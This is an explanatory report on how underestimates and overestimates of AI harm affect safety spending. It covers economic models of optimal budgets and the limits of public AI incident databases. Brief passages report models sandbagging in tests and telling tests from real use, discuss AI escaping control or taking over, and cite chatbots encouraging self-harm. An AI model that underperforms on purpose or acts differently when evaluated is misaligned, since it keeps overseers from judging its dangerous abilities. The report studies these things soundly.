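# How biases in estimates of AI-caused harm affect the case for frontier AI safety spending

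## From an estimate of harm to a safety budget

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and code, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out computer tasks by themselves. The companies that build them devote some of their money, staff and computing power to preventing them from doing harm, and governments and charities also fund some of this work. How much they should spend depends partly on how much harm they expect, and their estimates of that harm can be wrong. If people underestimate the harm from AI, by how much do they underspend on safety?

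Some estimates imply that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put spending on AI safety research at close to zero percent of world output. They calculate that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even using the risk estimates of AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are at the very bottom of the expert range. With a gap that wide, spending would still be too low even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Decisions about particular safeguards can be much closer, so errors in the estimates may change the outcome.

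### Three kinds of harm estimate

People use the phrase "harm from AI" for quantities that have different units and come from different evidence.

One is harm already done, measured in victims or dollars lost over some past period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. According to the report, systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain scarce. Public incident databases, which collect reports of such events, are one attempt to fill this gap. Arguments for fraud detection, content filters and compensation for victims mostly draw on harm already done.

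Another is the harm that present systems could do if somebody misused them or a safeguard failed. The evidence for this comes mainly from tests. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons. The case for those safeguards rested on what the models might be able to do, so the absence of past attacks would have done little to weaken it.

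The last is the probability of a future catastrophe within a stated period, often from systems that do not exist yet. Arguments for spending some percentage of national income on AI safety depend almost entirely on this probability. The economist Charles Jones, for example, starts his model of optimal spending from a 1% chance of extinction over roughly the next decade.

Confusing the three quantities leads to bad arguments on both sides. A person who infers from a short list of incidents that catastrophe is unlikely is using past harm to judge the risk from future systems. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas. If that was right, there would have been no incidents of this kind to record, whether the future risk was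 large or small. The opposite mistake is to raise a forecast of extinction because victims of AI fraud rarely go to the police. Tenfold underreporting of scams is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The three quantities are somewhat connected, since incidents can reveal how systems fail and test results inform forecasts, but anyone who applies a correction for one quantity to another has to explain why it applies.

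### Bias and the bias factor

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted frauds in a country in one year. Four research teams survey the population and estimate 940, 1,060, 1,010 and 990. These estimates have random error, because some are slightly high and others slightly low, but their average is 1,000. Now suppose the teams use police files instead, and victims report only half of the frauds. The teams estimate 470, 530, 505 and 495, and the average is 500. These estimates have bias, a systematic error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. Adding more teams that use police files would not remove the bias, because the average would stay near 500.

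The bias factor is the true value divided by the estimate, in this case 1,000 / 500 = 2. For a single step in the counting process, it equals 1 divided by the retention rate, the share of harmful events that remain after that step. If half of the events are reported, the factor for the reporting step is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A factor of 1 means no bias, and a factor below 1 means an overestimate. If the teams had counted 1,250 frauds because they included some that didn't involve AI, the factor would be 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8.

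The number of frauds has a true value, even if nobody knows it. The probability of a catastrophe is harder to check, because the event will happen once or never and no later count will show whether 1% was correct. A bias factor for such an estimate compares it with the estimate that the same evidence would support without the error in question. This comparison is still useful, but it leaves more room for dispute.

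### What a risk is worth

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of an accident that would cost $500 million is an expected harm of $5 million. To put deaths and money on the same scale, economists use the value of a statistical life. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Labor politician Andrew Leigh, explains that researchers derive this figure from estimates of what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a statistical life is 1,000 times that, or $10 million. The figure summarises how people trade money against small risks and is not the price of any particular person's life.

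Ten million dollars is also roughly what United States agencies use when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI. To remove a 1% risk of death, a person would be willing to pay

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000.

Willingness to pay here means the most that a person or a society would give up to eliminate a risk. The estimate is more than average output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000 a year. Jones explains that it can be this large because the payment protects all the remaining years of life, perhaps 40 or more, while output is an annual figure. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people can spread the cost over that time, at roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

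The evidence behind this method concerns small risks to individuals, so applying it to a risk as large as 1% for everyone at once is a stretch. People who have already given up a tenth of their income will also be less willing to give up another thousand dollars, so willingness to pay should grow more slowly than the risk once the sums get large.

With that reservation, a bias in the risk estimate changes the result by the same factor. If the true risk is 2% and the estimate was 1%, the $100,000 should have been $200,000. These sums are what people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend on a measure that removes only part of it also depends on mitigation effectiveness, the amount of risk that a given sum removes.

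The spending shortfall caused by underestimating harm depends on what safeguards cost. Suppose a company estimates a product's expected harm at $2 million when it is really $4 million, a bias factor of 2, and weighs the whole harm in its decisions. If a safeguard that would prevent all the harm costs $3 million, the company wrongly rejects it and underspends by $3 million. If the safeguard costs $1 million, the company buys it anyway, and if it costs $5 million, the company is right to reject it, so there is no shortfall in either case.

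In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a computer security breach, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (1/*e*, where *e* ≈ 2.718). It is often far lower, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, and advises organisations to keep their spending on review staff, automatic cut-offs and activity records below about a third of the harm they expect from the agents' actions. With a 37% ceiling, an organisation that estimates $10 million of expected harm would cap its budget at about $3.7 million. If the true figure is $20 million, the cap should have been $7.4 million. The ceiling is proportional to the estimate,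 but the best budget may not be. The book also points out a circularity, since an organisation that keeps no record of what its agents did cannot estimate the expected harm, and so cannot tell whether it is spending too much or too little on control.

How much a fixed budget achieves also depends on the starting risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one AI laboratory that moves computing power from paying customers to safety research. If the chance of catastrophe without the extra safety work is 75%, the shift lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, a shift on the same budget lowers it to 14%. Tripling the estimated starting risk therefore roughly doubles the reduction, from 11 percentage points to 24. Gan built the scenario on other people's judgments of risk, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

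### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power used to reduce harm from AI systems rather than to make them more capable. It includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them for dangerous abilities, monitoring for misuse after release and researching why models behave as they do. Spending by companies, governments and charities all counts.

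In practice, safety spending is hard to separate from other spending. Gan notes that outsiders have trouble telling safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can make systems more capable. Safety also has some costs that never appear as expenses, such as the revenue a company loses when it holds back a model for three months of further testing.

Published figures add to the difficulty because they use different denominators and can't be compared without conversion. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, a group of researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Growiec and Prettner use world output as the denominator.

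EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a rare internal estimate from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's stock-market filing that it spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of that year. If the July share also applied to those six months, and if the two sources' categories roughly match, safety work used roughly $360 million of computing power. Both assumptions are shaky, the first because it rests on a single week, and the total excludes salaries. Even this rough an estimate is impossible for most companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation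 that tracks the industry, divides the spending of three AI companies into research computing, other computing, staff and the rest, with no separate line for safety.

### Harm that falls on others

Companies may spend too little on safety even if they estimate harm perfectly. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because many harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor buy the product, so developing it costs the company less than it costs society. When someone uses an AI system to create a fake intimate image, for example, the victim suffers the psychological and social damage. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It is also unclear how far existing liability law would make developers pay. Finally, a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

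Jones sees the same problem among the leading laboratories, whose actions impose "huge externalities", or costs that fall on outsiders. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he compared their race to a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory carries on because it thinks that slowing down alone would change little and that it may be safer than its competitors. Leigh's lecture extends the point to governments. If one country pays to lower the risk of extinction, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The people with the most to lose are mostly unborn and have no say in any budget.

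This argument is separate from the argument about biased estimates, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a product has an expected harm of $100 million, a tenth of which would fall on the company that makes it. If the company knows the exact figure and considers only its own losses, it will pay up to $10 million for a safeguard that removes the whole risk, while society would want it to pay up to $100 million. If the company also underestimates the harm by a factor of 2, it believes the total is $50 million and will pay only up to $5 million. Perfect data would raise that limit only to $10 million. Closing the remaining $90 million gap is a matter for liability law, taxes or regulation.

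Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world underinvests in AI safety also doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being too low, because they use one of the lowest estimates available. Some claims that the world spends too little on AI safety would therefore hold even if the data had no biases.

### Errors in the other direction

Estimates of harm can also be too high. Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice tests on which models find the right answer through shortcuts, so the scores exaggerate the models' abilities. Good results before release often fail to carry over into practical work, and an estimate of danger based on such results will also be too high. Bengio and colleagues report errors in the opposite direction too. In experiments, some models have performed below their real ability during testing (sandbagging), and models have become more likely to tell a test from real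 use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

Overestimates also do harm. Money spent guarding against an exaggerated danger can't be spent on a real one, and Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work. Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel, because they can differ in size. For example, shortcuts might inflate a model's score on a chemistry exam by a tenth while sandbagging hides half of its ability to plan laboratory work, or the proportions might be reversed. A list of reasons why an estimate is too low shows only that some errors push it down. To show that the estimate is too low overall, someone has to compare the size of those errors with the size of the errors that push it up, separately for each kind of evidence.

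## Economic models of how much to spend

Jones uses the American response to Covid-19 as a rough guide to what people will give up when their lives are at stake. Faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. If avoiding a 0.3% risk was worth 4% of GDP, avoiding a 1% risk from AI might be worth a good deal more, and Jones builds a model to estimate how much.

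### The choice in Jones's model

The model uses one typical person to represent everyone. Each year for ten years, this person divides their income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. After ten years, either the catastrophe kills everyone, or the danger passes for good and the person lives out a normal life. AI arrives regardless of what the person does. The main version of the model gives no weight to future generations.

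Spending more on mitigation lowers the risk but leaves less for consumption now. The best share of income to spend on mitigation is the one at which the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption.

To find that share, Jones needs a formula for how the risk falls as spending rises. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation each year, the probability of extinction is

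δ(s) = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ks)].

With no spending, e^(−ks) equals 1 and the probability is δ0, the baseline risk. As spending grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches (1 − φ) × δ0, so φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. The constant *k* measures how effective mitigation is. Jones sets it using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one year's GDP on mitigation. His baseline value for ξ is 0.5, which over a ten-year period gives k = −10 × ln(1 − 0.5) = 6.93.

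| Quantity | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones offers no measurements for φ or ξ, which is one reason his ranges are so wide. His value of life is better supported. He divides the usual $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, which gives about 180 years of consumption. Jones then keeps three quarters of that value, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. He also discounts the future at 1% a year, and the two reductions leave about 122 years of consumption.

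He also assumes that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less, in proportion to the square of their consumption. Somebody who has given up half of it values the next dollar four times as much. The cost of the last dollar spent on mitigation is therefore 1/(1 − s)², and its benefit is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × δ0 × e^(−6.93s). When the two are equal,

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ0 × (1 − s)².

Jones does not print the condition in this reduced form, but solving it reproduces the results he reports.

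### The shares that come out

At the baseline risk of 1%, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the baseline risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best share by only about half, because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and is a greater sacrifice.

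The baseline risk, the removable fraction φ and the value of life enter the condition only as a product, so halving any one of them has the same effect on the budget. In Jones's results, a value of life of $5 million gives the same 8.3% as a risk of 0.5%. Errors in these quantities can therefore cancel. Someone who underestimates the risk by a factor of 2 and overestimates φ by the same factor will still arrive at the right budget.

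Mitigation effectiveness has a different effect, because the best share rises and then falls as effectiveness increases. If one year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%. At 50% it is 15.8%, and at 80% it drops back to 12.5%. There is little point in paying for mitigation that hardly works, while very effective mitigation needs a smaller budget to remove most of the risk it can. At 80%, the lower spending removes 87% of the removable risk, compared with 67% in the baseline. Evidence that safety research is more productive than people thought could therefore justify a larger or smaller budget.

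Counting even one future generation, as numerous as the people alive now, raises the best share in Jones's model to 29.5%. His argument doesn't rely on counting future people, though. As he notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley had already argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risks without giving any weight to future generations.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also solves the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he lets the baseline risk range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%.

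The 8.1% is an average of the best shares from runs that each assume the true values are known, but a government has to pick one budget without knowing them. Suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, with everything else at its baseline. The best shares are zero and 22.1%, which average 11%. But welfare in the model changes in proportion to the risk, so the government should act on the expected risk of 1% and spend 15.8%. Averaging the best shares can also give too high a budget. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.4%, the best shares average 2.9%, but the expected risk is 0.2%, for which the best budget is zero. When all of Jones's inputs vary across his ranges at once, the best single share is roughly 10.5%, compared with his average of 8.1%.

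### What a biased risk estimate does to the budget

The reduced condition shows what happens when the risk estimate is wrong. Jones does not make these comparisons, but they follow directly from his baseline values.

Suppose the true baseline risk is 1%, so that the right budget is 15.8% of GDP. An estimate that is too low by a factor of 2 gives a budget of 8.3%, about half the right amount. An estimate of 0.25%, which is too low by a factor of 4, gives about 0.6%, one twenty-fifth of the right amount, and an estimate that is too low by a factor of 5 gives a budget of zero.

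The budget falls to zero when even the first dollar, which is the most productive, does less good than it would if someone kept it. If *s* is zero, the condition becomes 1 = 423 × δ0, so this happens when the baseline risk is below 1/423, or about 0.24%.

If the true risk is 10%, the same errors matter much less. The right share is then 39.5%, and an estimate of 5% gives 32.6%. Either level of spending removes most of the removable risk, so the extra spending would achieve little. Bias therefore matters most when the true risk is a few times the threshold. In the model, almost any estimate leads to very large spending when the true risk is far above the threshold, and underestimating the risk changes nothing when it is below.

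Overestimates waste money over the same range of risks. If the true risk is 0.2% and the estimate is 1%, people give up 15.8% of their income when the best choice was to give up nothing. If the true risk is 1%, the welfare loss from a fivefold underestimate is about 40% larger than from a fivefold overestimate. For twofold errors, it is about 30% larger. In this model, spending too little is therefore only somewhat worse than spending too much.

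### The Gordon–Loeb ceiling

The Gordon–Loeb rule caps protective spending at about 37% of the expected loss. It suits harms that recur often enough for a company to learn their cost from its own records. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains the model's basic principle, which is that a company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for two broad classes of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach, and the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov later extended it to many more.

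The limit is easy to derive when risk falls exponentially with spending, as it does in Jones's formula. Let *L* be the expected loss with no protection, and let spending *z* reduce it to L × e^(−kz). The last dollar spent saves one dollar when k × L × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kL)/k. Spending as a fraction of the loss is then ln(kL)/(kL), which is largest when kL = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%.

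Under the same formula, the ceiling changes in proportion to the estimated loss, but the best budget does not. A company with an expected loss of $10 million and a value of *k* that puts its best budget exactly at the ceiling should spend $3.68 million. If it underestimates the loss by half, the ceiling halves to $1.84 million, but the best budget falls to $1.13 million. A company with the same *k* and an expected loss of $100 million should spend $12.15 million, and halving its estimate reduces that to $9.60 million. The error cuts spending by $2.55 million in both cases, which is 69% of the first company's budget and 21% of the second's.

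The ceiling depends on protection becoming gradually less productive as spending rises. Suppose instead that the expected loss is $10 million and that each million spent removes the same amount of risk, until $9 million has removed all of it. Each million then saves about $1.11 million, so the company should spend the full $9 million, or 90% of the expected loss. It should spend the same amount on a single all-or-nothing safeguard that costs $9 million. Some AI safeguards may be all-or-nothing, because a monitoring system that misses half of the dangerous requests may give little protection against an attacker who can try again.

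### Years and decades in Jones's figures

Jones's formula has the exponential form, so his results should stay within the 37% ceiling, but they far exceed it. If a catastrophe is valued at 122 years of consumption, the removable half of a 1% risk is an expected loss of about 0.6 years of income. The ceiling would be about 0.22 years of income, or 2.2% of income a year for ten years. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of income, more than twice the entire loss it is meant to reduce.

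The problem is also clear in dollars. At $56,000 a year, 15.8% is about $8,800 per person, or $88,000 over the decade. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $23,000 at Jones's own discounted value of life. His introductory estimate of 5 to 10% of income a year for removing all of a 1% risk also points to a lower figure, since the model recommends spending more than that to remove only a third of the risk.

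The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the ten-year period of spending as one year. This would make no difference for a danger lasting one year, but for one lasting ten years it understates the cost of mitigation relative to its benefit by a factor of ten. Counting all ten years of lost consumption replaces 423 with 42.3 in the condition, and the best shares change as follows.

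| Baseline risk | Best share as the model stands | Best share when all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The risk threshold above which spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, so at Jones's baseline risk of 1% the best budget is zero. By a rough calculation, the best budget is also zero in more than four fifths of runs over his original ranges. With the wider range of risks, from 0 to 10%, the best single budget is still between 5 and 6% of GDP.

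Bias has the same effect as before, but at risks ten times higher. A true risk of 10% now justifies spending 15.8%, but an estimate of 5% reduces that to 8.3%, and an estimate of 2% reduces it to zero. In the surveys that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. On the corrected scale, those answers are in the range where a bias factor of 2 to 5 matters most, whereas in the uncorrected model they are well above the threshold.

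### Willingness to pay after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner use a different method to get their higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI systems have taken over the world's important decisions and calculate what share of consumption a planner would give up, in every future year, to be certain those systems are safe. They don't model how spending reduces risk, so their figures measure willingness to pay, and the best budget could be well below them.

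Their low-risk case combines a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone immediately with a further 1% chance that it does so after 50 years. If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and safe AI would make the economy grow at 30% a year, the planner would give up 25% of consumption to make the AI safe. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, this figure ranges from 12% to 98%. These results assume that a given percentage rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. Under the stronger aversion to risk that most empirical studies find, the planner would either refuse to build such AI or pay almost everything to make it safe.

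Willingness to pay has no threshold because the calculation doesn't consider whether the first dollar spent has any effect. At low risks, it is roughly proportional to the risk estimate. Calculations from their equations show that halving both probabilities in the 25% case gives 13%, and dividing them by ten gives just under 3%. At high risks, willingness to pay levels off, as Jones's shares do. When both probabilities are 10%, the planner would give up 94% of consumption, and halving them only reduces that to 76%.

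Growiec and Prettner describe the low-risk case as consistent with Yann LeCun's estimate, which is below 0.01%. To match that figure, they suppose a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which puts the probability of a takeover at 0.5%. They stress that the 50% and 1% are their own illustrations. The planner starts paying only once a takeover has happened, so the claim that even LeCun's estimate justifies giving up 10% of consumption holds only from that point. If society had to start paying now, before knowing whether there would be a takeover, its willingness to pay would be about 200 times smaller, or roughly 0.14% of consumption in the 25% case and 0.06% in the lowest case.

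The figures also depend on the ratio of today's consumption to the minimum needed to survive, which determines how much the planner values a life. The published results are consistent with a ratio of about 47,000, as if a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If survival costs $500 a year, the 25% becomes 19% and the lowest figure falls from 12% to 6%. The timing of the payments has a larger effect.

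### Spending on safety and the pace of AI

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's model at a conference and questioned how far it could rely on the comparison with the pandemic. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023), he points out that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and that the cost of fighting it was well defined. (The printed date must be a mistake, because the slides discuss a 2025 paper.) The risk from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think the 4% of GDP was the right amount.

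Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it. That is what the country has been willing to spend, which may be too little, so it doesn't settle how much the country should spend on AI safety. It does show that a budget of 8 or 16% of GDP would be far outside normal politics. Lashkari also mentions catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Models based on the value of a statistical life leave these out.

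Lashkari's more fundamental objection is that Jones's model treats the development of AI as fixed and lets people buy safety separately. He argues that in practice most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. For example, compulsory testing before release also delays a system's benefits, while research that makes systems more reliable may bring more powerful ones sooner. Lashkari put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP at the time. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about sixteen times as large, and it is hard to see what most of the money could have bought.

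An earlier model by Jones, from 2024, deals directly with the pace of AI, and Lashkari compares the two models. In the earlier one, society chooses how long to keep using a technology that raises consumption at a rate *g* while adding a risk of extinction at a rate δ. Society should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six years of consumption, and g/δ at about ten, so society should continue for now.

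A biased estimate can reverse this decision. If the true risk is twice the estimate, g/δ is five instead of ten. A year of life is then already worth more than the limit, and society should stop. This error does more harm than an insufficient safety budget, because society proceeds when it should not. Overestimating the risk by a factor of two would not change the present decision, but it could lead society to stop sooner.

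Lashkari also doubts that human extinction is simply the sum of everyone's individual deaths. He notes that the model leaves out aversion to unknown probabilities and the chance to learn more before acting.

### Actual spending and the next billion dollars

There does not seem to be a public total for safety spending in 2025 or 2026. Growiec and Prettner rely on older figures: about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people working in 2022 on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They acknowledge that the number of people has surely grown. The most recent figure for a single company is the rough figure for Anthropic of about $360 million of computing power for safety in the first half of 2026.

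If Anthropic kept up that rate for a full year and ten organisations each spent as much, which is a generous guess, the total would be about $7 billion, or 0.025% of American GDP (about $29 trillion). One percent of GDP would be about forty times as much, and 8% would be more than three hundred times as much.

Deciding whether the world should spend more is thus simpler than deciding how much it should spend in total. About 340 million people live in the United States. At Jones's discounted value of $6.8 million per life, another billion dollars is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 4 in 10 million. If the baseline risk is 1%, the money has to eliminate at least 1/23,000 of that risk. If that estimate is ten times too high and the risk is 0.1%, the money has to eliminate at least 1/2,300 of it. This calculation counts only American lives, and including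 everyone else's would lower these thresholds.

These thresholds are low, but Jones's baseline formula doesn't meet the first one. With income at $56,000 a person, as in his model, the formula implies that the first billion dollars removes about one part in 55,000 of the risk. At a 1% risk, the money would need to be a little more than twice as effective to meet the threshold. But the formula is a guess about what spending an entire year's GDP could accomplish, extrapolated back to the first billion. Researchers who start with the most promising and least expensive work could easily do several times better. They could also do worse if the money goes to work that would have happened anyway or that mainly makes AI systems more capable.

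The case for spending more is therefore more robust than any of the percentages. If the baseline risk is 5 or 10%, the next billion dollars passes the test even under Jones's formula with all ten years of cost included. At 1%, it passes only if early safety work is moderately more productive than the formula implies. At LeCun's figure of 0.01%, it would have to remove 1/230 of the risk, and the case becomes doubtful. Correcting a twofold underestimate of the risk halves the share of it that the next billion must remove. Hardly anyone could claim to know within a factor of 2 how much a billion dollars of safety research achieves, so for budgets close to today's, uncertainty about how well the research works can easily outweigh a bias of that size in the estimate of harm.

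## Public records of AI incidents

Estimates of the harm AI has already done draw mostly on three public databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports.

### How the databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in articles about incidents that they come across, though some also set up keyword alerts or translate foreign coverage. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new event. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named people, so what those people happen to read strongly influences what the database contains.

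The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 groups a day that involve AI into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could have led to harm) and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

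The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), takes submissions from the public and has people review them. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the database defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public.

Other collections often reuse the same cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *How is AI harming us?*, classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity. It warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and reclassifying the cases doesn't remove that bias.

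### From a harmful event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Suppose it turns down a shopkeeper in Lima. He may not notice that anything went wrong, because he can't see that the bank also refused his neighbours. If he does suspect unfair treatment, he may blame a bank employee rather than an AI system. The bank may replace the model without keeping a record of its decisions. If a record survives, somebody who has it must make it public, and the bank has little reason to. A journalist then has to write about it, probably in Spanish, and a volunteer or a news service has to pick up the story. Finally, an editor looking for a single event may find only a pattern of refusals and leave it out.

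An incident goes unrecorded if any one of these steps fails, so moderate losses at each step multiply into a large overall loss. A fatal self-driving car crash in California passes nearly all of these steps within a day.

Companies seldom make incidents public themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three databases and merged duplicate records, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It compared these with companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Such reports must warn investors of important risks. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these cases, neither the last report before the event nor the first one after it mentioned that type of risk. Companies reported the event itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, so a count of these incidents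 from the filings alone would have a bias factor of about 58.

The filings did not mention the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, compared with 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The legal standard for disclosure is what matters to investors, and harm to the general public rarely costs a company much.

All 1,901 incidents came from databases, so the study can't show how many events neither the press nor the company revealed. It also leaves out companies that don't file these reports, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. The result also depends on how closely a warning has to match an incident. When the researchers counted any mention of AI harm as a warning, the share of incidents without one fell from 50% to 26%.

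### Slow, private and diffuse harms

News reports cover sudden events with identifiable victims much better than harm that builds up over months or years. Li and colleagues point out that both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event. A gradual decline in people's creative skills, for example, would probably not appear in either, even if it became serious.

Private harms can also be almost completely missing from public records. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD monitor, three individual cases remained.

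Mengesha and colleagues based that figure on data from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to an estimate of all US chatbot users, then multiplied by the share of undesirable answers that OpenAI had found in its models. The result is probably too high, because OpenAI measured those shares on especially challenging conversations and the calculation applies them to all the conversations. The estimate also counts bad answers, most of which don't lead to suicide or physical self-harm, whereas the three cases all involved one or the other. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, 40,000 conversations would remain, and the databases would have recorded almost none of them.

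The same problem affects comparisons between harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main cause. The most common harm was to the child's dignity or identity (475 incidents), and 316 of these incidents involved sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates. Psychological harm was second (409 incidents), and 79 of these involved addiction or compulsive use.

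Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a ranking of what harms children most. A fake nude image circulating at a school is an event that parents, police and reporters can describe, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot usually isn't. A child-safety budget divided in proportion to the counts would put four times as much money into sexualisation as into compulsive use, whatever the true ratio of the two harms.

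The study also found that 779 incidents came mainly from how people and organisations used or governed the systems, and only 196 from faults in the models. That finding is tentative because the two coders agreed less on causes than on categories of harm, scoring 0.67 and 0.73 respectively (1 means perfect agreement).

### Counts without rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use leads to harm, and what share of the harmful events gets recorded. Suppose use doubles and the harm per use stays the same, while the share recorded rises from 5% to 10% because more journalists cover AI. The count then quadruples, although true harm only doubles. The bias factor, which is the ratio of true harm to recorded harm, falls from 20 to 10, so the later count is proportionally more accurate even though the rise in the count overstates the rise in harm.

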